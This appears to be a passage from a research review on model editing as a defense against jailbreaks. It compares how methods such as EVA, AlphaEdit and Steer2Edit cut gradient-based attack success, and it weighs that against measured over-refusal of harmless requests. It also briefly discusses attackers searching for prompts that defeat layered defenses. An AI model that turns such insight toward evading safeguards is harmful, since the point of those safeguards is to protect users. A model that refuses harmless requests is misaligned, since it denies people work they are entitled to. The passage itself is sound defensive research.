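On Llama 3.1, EVA reduced the average success of the gradient-based attack from 54.5% to 0.75% when every edit aimed for the same short refusal, but only to 21.25% when each edit aimed for a refusal tailored to its request. Wang, Qiu and colleagues think a single target is easier to optimize. Crosstalk in a linear memory is another possible reason. If all the corrections lead to the same refusal, positive overlaps with a new request reinforce each other, so the crosstalk that damages factual edits helps the safety edit. This may also be why editing for one category of harm reduced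 attack success in others.

The same reinforcement can make a model refuse too much. The researchers also tested models that accept images, where an edit needs a key from one of the many image tokens. Picking that token at random on Qwen2.5-VL 7B stopped every attack in the test, but the model's score on a general benchmark fell from 56.9 to 10.4 because almost every input triggered the edit. Choosing the token that the harmful word attended to most also stopped every attack in that test, and kept the score at 55.5.

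The text models lost less. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation on a ten-point scale, four of the five lost between 0.3 and 0.6 points, and Vicuna gained slightly. But general benchmarks are a weak test for over-refusal because they probably contain few harmless uses of the edited words, such as a question about a "life hack".

### Why AlphaEdit barely changed refusal

In another test, a closed-form edit had almost no effect on refusal. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, adapted AlphaEdit to make Llama 2 7B Chat refuse harmful requests more often under two kinds of attack. The average refusal rate rose from 49.9% to 50.3%. They conclude that the null-space constraint is too restrictive for controlling behavior.

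Yang and colleagues' finding about AlphaEdit's default projector counts against this. The projector removes too few directions to be what stops an edit from working.

However, Fang and colleagues compute their projector from Wikipedia facts, while Sun, Yan and colleagues computed theirs from harmless instructions to a chatbot. Harmful instructions share the format and much of the vocabulary of harmless ones. If this projector removed the directions that both kinds of instruction use, little of the harmful keys may have remained for the edit to act on. This explanation has no direct support yet, but repeating the edit without the projector would test it.

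*Steer2Edit*'s second explanation is that a change to one feed-forward layer is too local, because safety depends on many layers and mostly on attention heads. Two results on the same model are evidence against this. DINM changed a single feed-forward matrix in Llama 2 7B Chat and, even without its added sentence, raised safe responses to unseen attacks from 21.2% to 52.2%. EVA changed only feed-forward matrices, though in several layers, and nearly eliminated successful attacks. Attention heads may still be a better place to edit, but editing feed-forward matrices can evidently improve safety too.

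A third possibility is that the edit wrote the wrong values. The AlphaEdit baseline copied the layer's outputs from texts in which the model refused, instead of doing the usual search for a value that produces the desired output. One layer's output during a refusal may not be enough to cause a refusal. If the gain G from this correction is smaller than the lead L, p_min is above 1, and the model will still comply at the edit key even if the matrix returns exactly the value the editor wrote. A looser projector wouldn't help, because the projection acts only on keys and can't turn the correction in a better direction.

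The paper's own method did much better, raising the refusal rate to 88.2% with small closed-form changes to many attention heads and feed-forward neurons. But average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks fell from 35.5% to 28.0%, and the model refused 66.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 60.1%. Each change is still linear in its input, so the method has the same difficulty separating harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

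### One layer of defense

A safety edit can be useful without a worst-case guarantee, because developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. EVA took 0.4 hours to edit Vicuna 7B on one graphics processor, while the four defenses it was compared with took between 0.6 and 6.2 hours. A developer could therefore have an edit against a new jailbreak the same day they learn of it. EVA let through 6.7% of attacks, about the same as the best of the other defenses (7.3%), and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

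The developer can also run the known jailbreak on the edited model to see whether the edit stops it. If the edit also stops all of n fresh prompts from the same source, the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Testing harmless requests shows how many the model now refuses. If the edit does too much damage, the developer can restore the old weights. A gated edit would affect fewer harmless requests, but it would also miss more variants of the harmful ones.

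An edit adds more to other safeguards when it fails on different requests than they do. If attacks get past the edit 11% of the time and past a separate filter 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, about 1.1% get past both. If an attacker searches for prompts that defeat both, the failures are no longer independent, and the figure could be as high as 10%. A filter that examines the model's output probably complements an edit better than one that looks for the same harmful words in the request.

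A safety edit only works while the developer controls the model. Anyone who has downloaded both the original and edited weights can undo the edit by going back to the original.
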